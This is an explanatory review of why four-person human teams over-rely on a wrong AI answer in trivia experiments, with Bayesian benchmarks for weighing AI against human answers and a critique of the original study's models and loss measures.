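# Why human teams struggle to weigh a wrong AI answer against correct human answers

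## The finding and the ideas behind it

Human–AI group decision making is the study of how several people using one or more AI systems arrive at a single answer. Researchers examine how people judge the quality of an AI's answers, how much weight they give those answers relative to their colleagues' views, and whether the group is more accurate than its members would be alone. One problem they have found arises when the AI is wrong and someone in the group is right.

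A four-person quiz team illustrates the problem. The team must agree on which element has the chemical symbol W. Two members have picked tungsten, which is correct, one has picked titanium and one tin. They are unsure, so they consult an AI agent, a program that returns one of the options on the answer sheet. It returns titanium. The team talks for a few seconds and submits titanium, although half its members had the correct answer before consulting the AI.

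The finding comes from experiments at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which teams of four answered trivia questions and could consult an AI agent at a small cost. In *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making*, Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues (2022) reported that team members came to judge one another's ability accurately but had "a difficult time appraising the AI agents". They also found that teams relied too much on an agent once they decided to consult it, and that people struggled to reconcile an agent's wrong answer with teammates' answers that might have been correct. Teams outperformed their individual members when the input came from people, or when the agent was right.

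The review covers all of this in one paragraph, without figures. *Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making* (Ye, Bullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment itself. It estimates that teams gave an agent's answer a very high weight relative to their own, but it does not compare the members' ratings of the agents with the agents' true accuracy. The claim about poor appraisal therefore has less published support than the claim about heavy reliance.

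### Judging an AI and using its answer

An appraisal is a person's estimate of how accurate a teammate or an AI agent is, and it builds up over many questions. On each question, the team must combine four human answers and one from the agent into a joint decision, a single answer that the group submits.

A team can judge accurately how reliable its sources are and still combine their answers badly. For example, its members might know that their agent is right seven times in ten and that their two best chemists agree on tungsten, yet drop tungsten because the agent's answer came last and seemed final. Another team, with the same agent and equally good chemists, might combine the answers well but wrongly believe that the agent is right 95 times in a hundred. Given that belief, overruling the chemists is sensible. The two errors can also cancel out. A team that underrates its agent but gives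 extra weight to whatever it hears last may give the agent about the right weight if the agent answers last.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the same distinction for one person working with one AI. They separate forming a correct belief about how often the AI is right from deciding whether to follow its recommendation in a particular case. Telling people the AI's measured accuracy may correct a false belief, but it would do little for someone who already knows the accuracy and fails to use it when deciding. For that problem, Guo and colleagues suggest better incentives, clearer displays, or "cognitive forcing", which means designing the task so that people have to think before they accept a recommendation.

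A team can lose a correct answer even when it weighs everyone's answers sensibly. An agent that is right nine times in ten deserves a good deal of weight, and a team that gives it that weight will occasionally choose its wrong answer over a member's correct one. To show that a team combined answers badly, a researcher has to show that it gave the agent more weight than was justified by the agent's record compared with the members' own.

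### How teams learn who is good

The Santa Barbara teams worked on intellective questions, which have a checkable correct answer. *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* (Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of influence among the human members of such teams, contrasts these with judgmental questions, which have no right or wrong answer. With intellective questions, a researcher can score every answer, and a team that sees the correct answer after each question can learn who tends to be right. Askarisichani and colleagues suggest that without such feedback, people might rely more on how confident a teammate seems.

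An influence weight is how much one member relies on another member, or on the AI, when forming an answer, expressed as a share of the total. In the 2020 study, each member distributed 100 chips among all four people on the team, themselves included, to show how much each had mattered to their own final answers. A member who keeps 40 chips, gives 40 to a strong teammate and gives 10 to each of the others has reported weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to one. Askarisichani and colleagues use "influence" and "appraisal" interchangeably, and on trivia questions the two may be similar, but a member can think a teammate is accurate and still give that teammate little influence. The Santa Barbara teams reported influence weights for one another but rated the AI agents' accuracy directly, so "good at appraising people, poor at appraising machines" compares answers to two different survey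 questions.

Transactive memory, an idea the psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced in the 1980s, is a group's shared knowledge of which member knows what. It lets members of a long-standing group rely on each other's knowledge instead of all learning the same things, and studies of many kinds of team have linked a well-developed transactive memory to better performance. In a quiz team, it may simply be a habit of deferring to one person on history and another on science. An AI agent fits awkwardly into this system because teammates see each other's answers to every question but see the agent's answer only when they consult it. Askarisichani and colleagues found that people were cautious about consulting the agents and did not explore their abilities enough, which would leave a team with little evidence of what the agents know.

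Groups struggle to weigh good and bad answers even when no AI is involved. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on collective choice, describes an "equality bias" in which small groups tend to give every opinion the same weight although their members differ in ability, so a poor answer from a weak member makes the group's decision worse. In the 2020 study, the less accurate members spread their chips more evenly. A fair test of the Santa Barbara finding would therefore compare wrong answers from an AI with wrong answers from people. If a confident but mistaken human teammate displaces correct answers just as often, the problem lies in group discussion and has little to do with the AI.

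### Leaning on machines and avoiding them

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contradicting information, even when that information is correct. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, aviation researchers described it first, and medical researchers later documented it among users of software that advises doctors. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), an experiment on hiring software, uses a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation, as the tungsten team did.

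Automation bias could explain the Santa Barbara result, but Askarisichani and colleagues did not test it. They define the term in a footnote and name it as a subject for future experiments. A team might also follow an agent simply because no member felt sure of the answer, which requires no special deference to machines.

Other research suggests the opposite behaviour. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people relied less on algorithms once they had seen the algorithms make mistakes. The Santa Barbara teams saw the correct answer after every question, so they regularly saw their agents make mistakes, and each mistake gave them a reason to trust the agents less. Even so, they relied on the agents too much.

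### Which cases the finding concerns

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means failing to follow it when it is right. What a team should do depends on whether the AI is right and whether any member already had the correct answer.

| | A member had the correct answer | No member had it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | The AI backs a correct member, and the team should settle on that answer. | The AI supplies the missing answer. Ignoring it is under-reliance. |
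| AI wrong | The case in the finding: the team should keep the member's answer. Adopting the AI's answer is over-reliance. | Every answer on the table is wrong. Adopting the AI's answer counts as over-reliance in some studies only. |

The disagreement over the bottom right-hand cell appears throughout the literature. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, that anybody who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, whatever they thought beforehand. Another ten counted over-reliance only when the person was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The remaining two used the label "beneficial over-reliance" for moving from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. The stricter definition fits the Santa Barbara finding better, because it counts only cases in which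 people had a correct answer to lose. It also gives smaller counts. In the quiz teams of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI misled people on only 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right.

In the top left-hand cell, the person and the AI already agree, so nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. A team differs because its members may disagree, and an agent that sides with one of them can tip the decision.

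Overall accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, doesn't show any of these distinctions. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 consultations, and some member had the correct answer beforehand in half of the cases where the AI was right and half of those where it was wrong. The cells in the top row then hold 40 cases each and those in the bottom row 10 each. A team that always adopts the AI's answer scores 80 and loses all 10 of the correct answers its members held when the AI was wrong. A second team keeps those 10 answers but rejects the AI's answer in 10 of the 40 cases where only the AI was right. It also scores 80, although its mistakes are the opposite of the first team's. The best possible score is 90.

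Counting how often people follow the AI does not solve the problem either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three. The paper's participants judged 12 loan applications, so at those rates the AI would be right on 8 and people would follow it on 8. If they override the AI on exactly the 4 applications it got wrong, they score 100%. If they instead override it on 4 that it got right, they score 33.3%.

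Guo and colleagues turn this observation into a measure. Let R be the best expected score that anyone could reach by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's on each case, and B the score that people in fact reach. Let R_m be the best score open to somebody who follows the AI exactly as often as those people do, but picks the occasions well. The shortfall then splits in two:

R − B = (R − R_m) + (R_m − B)

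The term R − R_m is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and R_m − B is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Here too, judging people's appraisals requires separate evidence, because people may follow an AI too often for reasons unrelated to what they believe about its accuracy, such as wanting to save effort.

Guo and colleagues also show that the usual definitions can lead to contradictory conclusions. In several experiments, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more. But when researchers sorted the errors in such experiments, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests they followed the AI too much.

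### Where the work came from

The Santa Barbara experiments combined a sociological tradition with computer science. Sociologists and mathematicians had long modelled discussion as repeated averaging, in which each person moves towards a weighted mean of the group's opinions, and the influence weights determine the group's final opinion. Noah Friedkin, the sociologist who co-wrote the 2022 review, had developed a version with Eugene Johnsen in which people also hold on to some of their initial opinion, and had tested it on human groups for years. Francesco Bullo had a background in mechanical engineering and dynamical systems, and Omid Askarisichani and Ambuj Singh in computer science. Computer science had its own methods for pooling unreliable sources, including algorithms that track how accurate each "expert" has been and weigh its advice accordingly. The US Army Research Office helped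 to fund the work.

The 2020 study was mainly about people. It used members' past accuracy, confidence and chat messages to predict how influence weights would shift, and the AI agents were an optional part of the design. Ye and colleagues made the agents the main focus in January 2022, and the review followed later that year.

An earlier survey that the review cites found that most research on people working with autonomous systems dealt with one human and one machine. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates a surge of experiments on reliance to around 2020 and traces their format to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. A wrong AI answer in that format can displace only the judge's own answer, whereas in a team it can displace several people's answers, and the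 members must also decide whose answer to defend.

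## Theory: how much an AI's answer should count against human answers

Judging how well a team weighed its answers requires a benchmark. For a question with four options and one correct answer, probability theory provides one by identifying the option most likely to be correct, given each source's answer and accuracy.

### From accuracy to weight

Suppose the four options start out equally likely. A source with accuracy p picks the correct option with probability p. When it errs, it picks one of the three wrong options at random, so each of those has probability (1 − p)/3. Now the source answers "titanium". That answer had probability p if titanium is correct, and (1 − p)/3 if tungsten is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds of titanium against tungsten by the ratio of the two:

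p ÷ [(1 − p)/3] = 3p/(1 − p)

The odds of titanium against either of the other options change by the same factor. A source that guesses at random has an accuracy of 0.25 and a factor of 1, so its answer doesn't change the odds. The factors of several sources can be multiplied if the sources are independent, meaning that once the correct answer is known, one source's answer doesn't help predict another's. For each option, the team should multiply the factors of every source that chose it, then submit the option with the largest product.

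Nitzan and Paroush derived the two-option version in 1982, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) applies the same model of errors to online workers who label data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which is about pooling the answers of several language models, proves that when sources are independent, no other rule based only on their accuracies and answers is right more often on average. All three add the logarithms of the factors, which picks the same winner as multiplying the factors.

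### Two people against an AI

Suppose two team members, each right half the time, answer tungsten and the AI answers titanium. Ignoring the rest of the team, each person's answer has a weight of 3. The weights multiply, so the two answers together have a weight of 9.

| AI's accuracy | AI counts | Two people count | Chance the AI's answer is correct | Chance the people's answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
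| 0.6 | 4.5 | 9 | 29% | 58% |
| 0.75 | 9 | 9 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 27 | 9 | 71% | 24% |
| 0.99 | 297 | 9 | 96% | 3% |

The rows differ only in the AI's accuracy, but that changes which answer the team should submit. Mistaking an AI with 0.6 accuracy for one with 0.9 lowers the team's chance of submitting the correct answer from 58% to 29%. The opposite mistake is worse here, because it lowers that chance from 71% to 24%.

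The Santa Barbara agents were right between 60% and 90% of the time, but Ye and colleagues told the teams only that each agent's accuracy was at least 50%. Someone who considers every accuracy from 50% to 100% equally likely should start by assuming an agent is right 75% of the time, which is the tie in the table. Whether the agent's answer should outweigh the human answers therefore depended on what the team then learned about its agent.

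By this standard, the team's decision to give up tungsten for titanium looks more reasonable than it did at first, because one member had picked titanium before the AI did. If all four members were right half the time, tungsten had a weight of 9, tin had 3, and titanium had 3 times the AI's weight. Titanium was the better choice if the AI was more accurate than a single member. If the AI was right 60% of the time, titanium was 51% likely to be correct and tungsten 34%.

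The logarithms of the factors also give influence weights. If an AI joins four people who each have an accuracy of 0.5, it should get about 26% of the total weight if its own accuracy is 0.6, and about 43% if it is 0.9.

### Confidence on the question at hand

A member who is right half the time on average may still be very sure of a particular answer. If a chemist is 95% sure of tungsten, that answer counts 3 × 0.95/0.05 = 57, enough on its own to outweigh the AI, which is right 90% of the time. This holds only if 95 of every 100 answers the chemist gives with that much confidence turn out right. If only 80 do, the chemist's answer counts 12 and the team should choose the AI's answer.

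Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, give an example in which three students judge whether a suspect is guilty. One is 76% sure that the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% sure of guilt. A simple majority vote would convict the suspect, but weighting the votes by confidence leads to acquittal with 75% confidence, because the two uncertain votes count for very little.

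They also tested whether people can do this. In seven groups of three, students watched rapid sequences of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair coin or a biased one had produced them. Each student saw a different sequence, so their evidence was independent. After discussion, the groups were about as accurate as the confidence-weighted rule, although they weighted their members' votes somewhat too equally. The experiment had only 21 participants, but it suggests that ordinary groups can reach the benchmark when all the sources are human.

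An AI's accuracy can also vary from question to question, but in the Santa Barbara experiments each agent had the same chance of being right on every question. A team could therefore have good reason to trust a human member more than usual on a chemistry question, but it never had good reason to trust the agent more than usual.

### What happens as the AI improves

An AI's weight grows much faster than its accuracy. When accuracy rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the factor rises elevenfold, from 27 to 297. An AI with 0.99 accuracy outweighs five agreeing people with 0.5 accuracy, whose combined factor is 243, but not two agreeing experts with 0.9 accuracy, whose combined factor is 729.

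Ai and colleagues state that a group gains nothing over its best source exactly when that source's factor is at least the product of all the others'. Four members who agree and are each 50% accurate have a combined factor of 81, so an AI that is more than about 96.4% accurate should outweigh them. If each member were 80% accurate, the AI would need to be about 99.99% accurate. A team can therefore outweigh a very accurate AI only if its members are fairly accurate themselves.

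Small differences in accuracy near 1 also become important and are hard to detect. An AI with an accuracy of 0.95 counts 57 and one with an accuracy of 0.99 counts 297, but the weaker AI still has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly.

### Sources that are not independent

Multiplying the factors is wrong when sources make the same mistakes. In an example from Meyen and colleagues, several radiologists read the same poor X-ray and are all misled by it. In the worst case, their diagnoses together count no more than a single one. Similarly, two quiz team members who learned the same false fact from the same textbook count 3 together, not 9. An answer should also count for less when it is a common mistake. If two-thirds of all wrong answers are titanium, a titanium answer from an AI at 0.9 counts 13.5 against tungsten instead of 27.

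*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether an AI's judgment is independent of a human's. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive flag makes the disease 6.5% likely, and two independent flags make it 83.1% likely. But if the AI only reproduced the doctor's reading of the same evidence, the probability would stay at 6.5% after both flags.

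Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating sources that share information as independent. Amin and colleagues model it by giving the person and the AI each a set of clues, and they define the overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If a person holds ten clues and the AI holds five of the same ten, the AI adds nothing new. But a person who treats its answer as new evidence counts those five clues twice and so gives too little weight to the other five. An informative AI can therefore make someone less accurate, which can never happen to a person who allows for the overlap.

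Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this happens for decisions with two options. Write λ for the overlap and β for trust, where β = 1 means that the person doesn't discount the AI's evidence at all. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, a weak enough AI does harm whenever

λ > 1 − β/2

The danger begins at 50% overlap with full trust and at 75% overlap with half trust. At 90% overlap, the AI does harm if its evidence is less than 80% as strong as the person's with full trust, or less than 60% as strong with half trust. Trusting the AI less therefore gives some protection against double-counting, but it also wastes evidence when the AI is strong.

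Good evidence shows that people neglect correlation among human sources. The review *Majority rules* covers experiments that told participants about the correlation outright, showed them the informants' past opinions, or explained that the informants had been chosen because they were likely to agree. Participants consistently failed to allow for the correlation. The evidence on AI is mixed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reports an experiment on belief updating, summarises a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also neglected the dependence between its prediction and their own information.

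Kong and colleagues looked for both errors in ChatBench, a data set in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw a response from one of two AI models, and answered again. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, even though they gave the AI only about 28% of the weight it deserved. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how much of the overlap people allowed for, partly because the overlap was small, at about 7% with GPT-4o and 13% with the smaller Llama model. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

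When GPT-4o disagreed with them, the workers adopted its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that used only their stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question adopted it 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. The workers therefore under-relied on GPT-4o, the reverse of the Santa Barbara result. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read the AI's response and judge its reasoning. The Santa Barbara agents returned only an option, without reasoning.

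### Answers that influenced one another

People's answers also become less independent when they hear each other. Suppose one member says "titanium" aloud, a second drops a weak hunch for tungsten and agrees, and a third follows the other two. Titanium now has three votes, but only one person's evidence supports it, so it should count 3, not 27. Economists call this an information cascade. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) points out that influence can also make a consensus more reliable, for instance when the early speakers know more than those who defer to them.

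People do not always notice whether others reached their answers independently. Richardson and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which informants each drew a ball from an urn and then guessed which colour was more common inside. When all the informants agreed, participants trusted them just as much if they had heard one another's guesses as if they had guessed in private.

Ye and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having each member record an answer before seeing anyone else's. The discussion after the AI's answer lacks this safeguard. If a member switches to titanium because that was the AI's answer, the switch adds no new evidence, and a team that treats it as another vote counts the AI's answer twice.

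### Questions chosen because they are hard

The Santa Barbara teams consulted an agent on only about a quarter of the questions, mostly when they were unsure. Members were probably less accurate than usual on those questions, while the agents' accuracy was fixed. Suppose members' accuracy falls from 0.5 overall to 0.35 on the questions they take to the agent. Each member's answer then counts about 1.6, and two that agree count 2.6, so even the 0.6 agent's answer should outweigh them. In a team of four, the agent's fair share of the influence rises from 26–43% to 44–63%.

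Heavy reliance on the agents may therefore have been partly reasonable, and a researcher who used the members' overall accuracy as the benchmark would exaggerate the error. Most real AI systems would also do worse on hard questions. An answer's weight should depend on its source's accuracy on the kind of question under discussion, so an AI that is right 75% of the time in general but 50% of the time on the questions people bring to it should count 3, not 9.

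### How opinions move in practice

*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes normative accounts of decision-making, which set out what people should do, from descriptive accounts of what they actually do. Bayes' rule is normative, while the weighted-averaging models that the Santa Barbara researchers drew on are descriptive.

In the version associated with Morris DeGroot, a person's next opinion is simply the weighted average of all current ones, their own included. The Friedkin–Johnsen version adds the pull of the starting opinion. If x_i(k) is person i's opinion in round k and w_ij is the influence weight that i gives to j, then

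x_i(k + 1) = (1 − w_ii) × Σ_j w_ij x_j(k) + w_ii x_i(0)

The weight w_ii that people give themselves also determines how firmly they hold to their starting opinion.

In a simple example, two members begin at 0 (tungsten) and an AI stays at 1 (titanium). Each member gives a weight of 0.4 to themselves, 0.4 to the other member and 0.2 to the AI. Under DeGroot's rule, their opinions rise to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59 over four rounds and continue to approach 1. The same happens however small the AI's weight is, as long as it is above zero and the discussion goes on long enough. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, the same members' opinions level off at 0.23, so they keep tungsten.

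Neither rule includes the AI's accuracy, so with these weights the members reach the same result whether the AI is right 60% or 99% of the time, unless experience has already changed the weights. Averaging also ignores the extra evidence from independent agreement. If three people are each 50% sure of tungsten, their average is 50%, but if their evidence is independent, the probability of tungsten under Bayes' rule is 90%.

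Askarisichani and colleagues, including Friedkin, write that, to their knowledge, the Friedkin–Johnsen model is the only one of its type whose predictions have been confirmed by a sustained series of experiments on people. But a model can accurately describe how people change their minds even when those people waste information. For example, in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) studied 29 human teams of five that pooled clues by chat to solve an imaginary art theft. Participants named the culprit correctly 66% of the time. A Bayesian model using the same clues and messages reached 77%, although the researchers had tuned it on the same data to perform as well as possible. Even without an AI on the team, people made too little use of what teammates told them and underweighted ambiguous clues.

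### A wrong answer can be the best bet

The main objection to reading over-reliance into a team's mistakes is that good decisions sometimes lead to wrong answers, and the factors can be used to work out how often. Suppose two members with 0.5 accuracy agree on tungsten and an AI with 0.9 accuracy answers titanium. A team that follows the AI will be right on about 71 of every 100 such questions, and on another 24 it will reject a correct answer from its two members. If it always sided with its members instead, it would get those 24 right but miss the 71. A team that rejects the AI in this situation and turns out to be right has made a bad decision and been lucky.

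The Santa Barbara finding is open to this objection because it concerns questions the agent got wrong, and the teams didn't know the agent was wrong when they chose.

A fairer test groups the questions by who gave which answer, before checking which answer was correct. If two members with an accuracy of 0.5 each agree on an answer, and the team repeatedly chooses the different answer of an agent with an accuracy of 0.6, it is weighing the answers badly unless it has some other reason to favour the agent. This holds even on the questions where the agent turns out to be right. Choosing the agent's answer would be sound if its accuracy were 0.9, even on the quarter of questions where the two members were correct.

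## The team experiment that produced the finding

Ye and colleagues at Santa Barbara did not publish the teams' decisions broken down by who gave which answer. But they describe the procedure and payoffs in enough detail for readers to work out what a sensible team would have done, and they fitted models to what the teams actually did.

### One question, step by step

Thirty teams of four each answered 45 trivia questions through the Platform for Online Group Studies, software for running team experiments. Each question had four possible answers and took two minutes:

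1. For 30 seconds, the members answered alone.
2. For another 30 seconds, they saw one another's answers and could discuss them by text chat.
3. They then had 15 seconds to decide whether to consult an AI agent, and which one. Four agents were available, but a team could consult only one per question.
4. In the last 45 seconds, they settled on the team's answer.

The platform then displayed the correct answer. All members had to choose the same answer or name the same agent, and if they consulted an agent, they had to agree again afterwards. A team that failed to agree got the question wrong.

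After every five questions, the members divided their 100 chips and rated the accuracy of all four agents, including any they had never consulted. Ye and colleagues base their analysis on the 270 questions, nine per team, that came with these ratings.

In their 2020 study, Askarisichani and colleagues used what appears to be the same procedure with 31 teams. Members working alone were right about half the time, and the average team reached agreement on 42 of the 45 questions.

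### When a consultation is worth its price

A correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one cost 1, and consulting an agent cost 1 whatever the result. Suppose a team has a probability p of being right without help. It can expect 4p − (1 − p) points, or 5p − 1. If consulting an agent raises that probability to q, the team can expect 5q − 1, minus the fee. Consulting therefore pays only if

5q − 2 > 5p − 1, or q − p > 0.2

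The agent has to raise the team's chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points, and how often it can do so depends on how the members' own answers are split. The table assumes each member is right half the time, independently of the others, and that the team combines all five answers by Bayes' rule.

| Members' answers | Share of questions | Chance that the best human answer is correct | Agent accuracy needed for consulting to pay |
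|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 6% | 96% | Consulting never pays |
| Three against one | 30% | 84% | Consulting never pays |
| Two agree, the others differ | 44% | 56% | Above 76% |
| Two against two | 14% | 45% | Above 58% |
| All four differ | 6% | 25% | Above 45% |

A team that has not yet tried its agents expects them to be 75% accurate. It should consult one when its four members split two against two or all give different answers, which happens on about 19% of questions. A team that has found an agent with 90% accuracy should also consult it when only two members agree, which brings the total to 64% of questions.

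The teams consulted an agent about 25.7% of the time. That is slightly more than the rate recommended in the table for a team with no experience of its agents, and much less than the rate for a team that has found a good one. Teams also learn from early consultations which agents to use later, a benefit the table doesn't include.

In the 2022 review, Askarisichani and colleagues attribute the low rate to risk aversion. The fee offers a simpler explanation for part of it, since on more than a third of questions even a perfect agent would not have been worth a point. The fee also helps to explain why teams might learn more about people than about machines, because they could see a teammate's answer for free but lost a point to see an agent's. According to the 2020 study, the incentives focused a team's attention on its members' relative expertise.

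### Four models of a team's choice

Ye and colleagues built four models, each of which predicts two decisions. The consulting decision has eight possible outcomes, because the team can submit one of four answers or ask one of four agents. The final decision, made after a consultation, has four possible outcomes.

The Bayesian model tracks how often each person and each agent has been right, and updates after every question. For example, if it starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely for someone who then gets seven of ten questions right, it estimates that person's accuracy at 67%. It combines the answers as if they were independent.

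The influence model uses the chips instead. It converts them into a centrality for each member, which is the member's share of the team's total direct and indirect influence. A member whom only one teammate trusts can have a high centrality if everyone else trusts that teammate. The model adds up the centralities of the members who gave each answer. It also averages the members' ratings of each agent, giving more weight to members with higher centrality.

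Both models use these figures to calculate the expected points for each action. They then convert those points into probabilities with the softmax function, a standard formula that makes an action with more expected points more likely, but not certain.

The other two models add prospect theory to the consulting decision. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people evaluate gambles. Losses weigh more heavily on them than equal gains, and they distort probabilities. In the version that Ye and colleagues used, a gain of x points has the value x^α and a loss of x points has the value −λx^β, where λ measures how much worse a loss feels than a gain. A probability p counts as

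exp(−(ln(1/p))^γ)

This formula is called the Prelec function. *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* (2018), a theoretical paper on chains of human and AI decisions, describes it as having significant empirical support. If γ is 1, people treat probabilities correctly. If γ is 0.5, a 90% chance feels like 72% and a 10% chance like 22%.

With these payoffs, loss aversion makes consulting only slightly less attractive, because a team that spends a point on advice and still gets the question wrong loses 2 points instead of 1. Without loss aversion, a team that is 50% sure of its own answer should consult if doing so raises its chance of being right above 70%. If losses count double, the threshold rises to about 71%.

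### Predicting whether teams consult

Ye and colleagues fitted the prospect-theory parameters separately for each team on 30 questions and tested all four models on the remaining 15. For the consulting decision, guessing at random among the eight actions gives a loss of 2.08, where lower is better. The Bayesian model had a loss of 1.08 and the influence model 1.14. Adding prospect theory cut these to 0.55 and 0.57. They conclude that a model of teams' decisions has to include risk.

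The size of that improvement depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the loss. They could see which action a team chose but not how likely the team had been to choose it. They therefore looked for the probabilities closest to the model's prediction that made the chosen action at least as likely as any other, and measured the mismatch between the two. Equal probabilities for all eight actions always meet that condition and give a loss of 2.08, so no model can do worse than chance by this measure.

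The measure also penalizes confident mistakes only lightly. Suppose a model assigns one action a probability of 99% and another 1%, and the team chooses the unlikely one. The loss is only 0.69, whereas the ordinary logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability the model assigned to the chosen action, would be 4.6.

An appendix also reports the ordinary loss, on which the advantage of prospect theory almost disappears. Adding prospect theory lowers the loss from 1.28 to 1.16 for the Bayesian model and from 1.17 to 1.11 for the influence model. The probability that a model typically gave to the team's actual choice rises from 28% to 31% for the Bayesian model and from 31% to 33% for the influence model, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

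Even that small gain may have nothing to do with attitudes to risk. The influence model calculates an agent's chance of being right by dividing its rating by the sum of all four agents' ratings. If a team rates every agent at 80%, the model treats each as 25% likely to be right, so consulting one seems to lose 0.75 points on average. At 80% accuracy, consulting one would gain 2 points on average. Fitting the model can offset this error, for instance by setting λ to zero so that losses no longer count.

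### Predicting the final answer

Prospect theory does not help explain which option a team finally submits. Once a team has paid for advice, it gains 3 points if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, whichever option it submits, so its attitude to risk gives it no reason to prefer one option over another. Its choice depends on how it combines the agent's answer with its own.

To find out, Ye and colleagues compared models that used all the answers with models that used only the agent's or only the members'.

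| Answers in the model | Bayesian model, main loss | Influence model, main loss | Bayesian model, ordinary loss | Influence model, ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members and agent | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Agent only | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Members only | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 1.24 |
| None (random guessing) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Under the ordinary loss, the members' answers alone predicted the team's final choice about as poorly as guessing. The agent's answer alone predicted it much better, and adding the members' answers did not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount. Under the main loss, adding them did improve it significantly. Both measures support the conclusion that teams mostly submitted the agent's answer.

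The evidence comes from few decisions. If Ye and colleagues used only the 270 questions with ratings, the teams made about 69 consultations, including about 23 by the ten teams used to test the models. If they used all 1,350 questions, the teams made about 347 consultations, including about 116 by those ten teams.

The comparison also can't distinguish deference from good judgment. When members split two against two, their answers alone give no basis for predicting which pair the team will back, so a model that ignores the agent will predict poorly even if the team is perfectly rational.

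### What the weight of 0.9 means

The figure behind the claim of heavy reliance is a single number, w, which Ye and colleagues estimated from 20 teams and checked on the other ten. In the influence model, the strength of each option after a consultation is

w × (the agent's rating, if the agent chose this option) + (1 − w) × (the centralities of the members who chose it)

The estimate of w was 0.9. Suppose all four members answer tungsten and the agent answers titanium. The members' centralities add up to 1, so tungsten has a strength of 0.1. If the team rates the agent's accuracy at 0.5, titanium has a strength of 0.45. Titanium therefore gets an 82% share and tungsten gets 18%. Under Bayes' rule, however, four agreeing members who are each right half the time would be 94% likely to be correct against such an agent.

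In this model, the team would choose titanium as long as it rated the agent above 0.11, which is worse than random guessing. Few teams would abandon a unanimous answer for an agent they rated so low. The result comes from applying the equation outside the cases it was meant for, and teams whose members all agreed had little reason to consult an agent.

A high weight is much easier to defend when the team is divided. The next table gives the weight at which the model's odds between the agent's answer and its strongest rival match the odds from Bayes' rule. It assumes that four equally influential members are each right 50% of the time, that the agent is right 75% of the time, and that the team rates the agent's accuracy correctly.

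| Members' answers | Agent's answer | Odds for the agent's answer under Bayes' rule | Matching weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agree, the others differ | Same as the pair's | 27 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Two against two | Same as one pair's | 9 to 1 | 0.84 |
| All four differ | Same as one member's | 9 to 1 | 0.73 |
| Two agree, the others differ | Same as a single member's | 3 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Three against one | Same as the single member's | 1 to 1 | 0.40 |
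| All four agree | Different | 1 to 9 | 0.13 |

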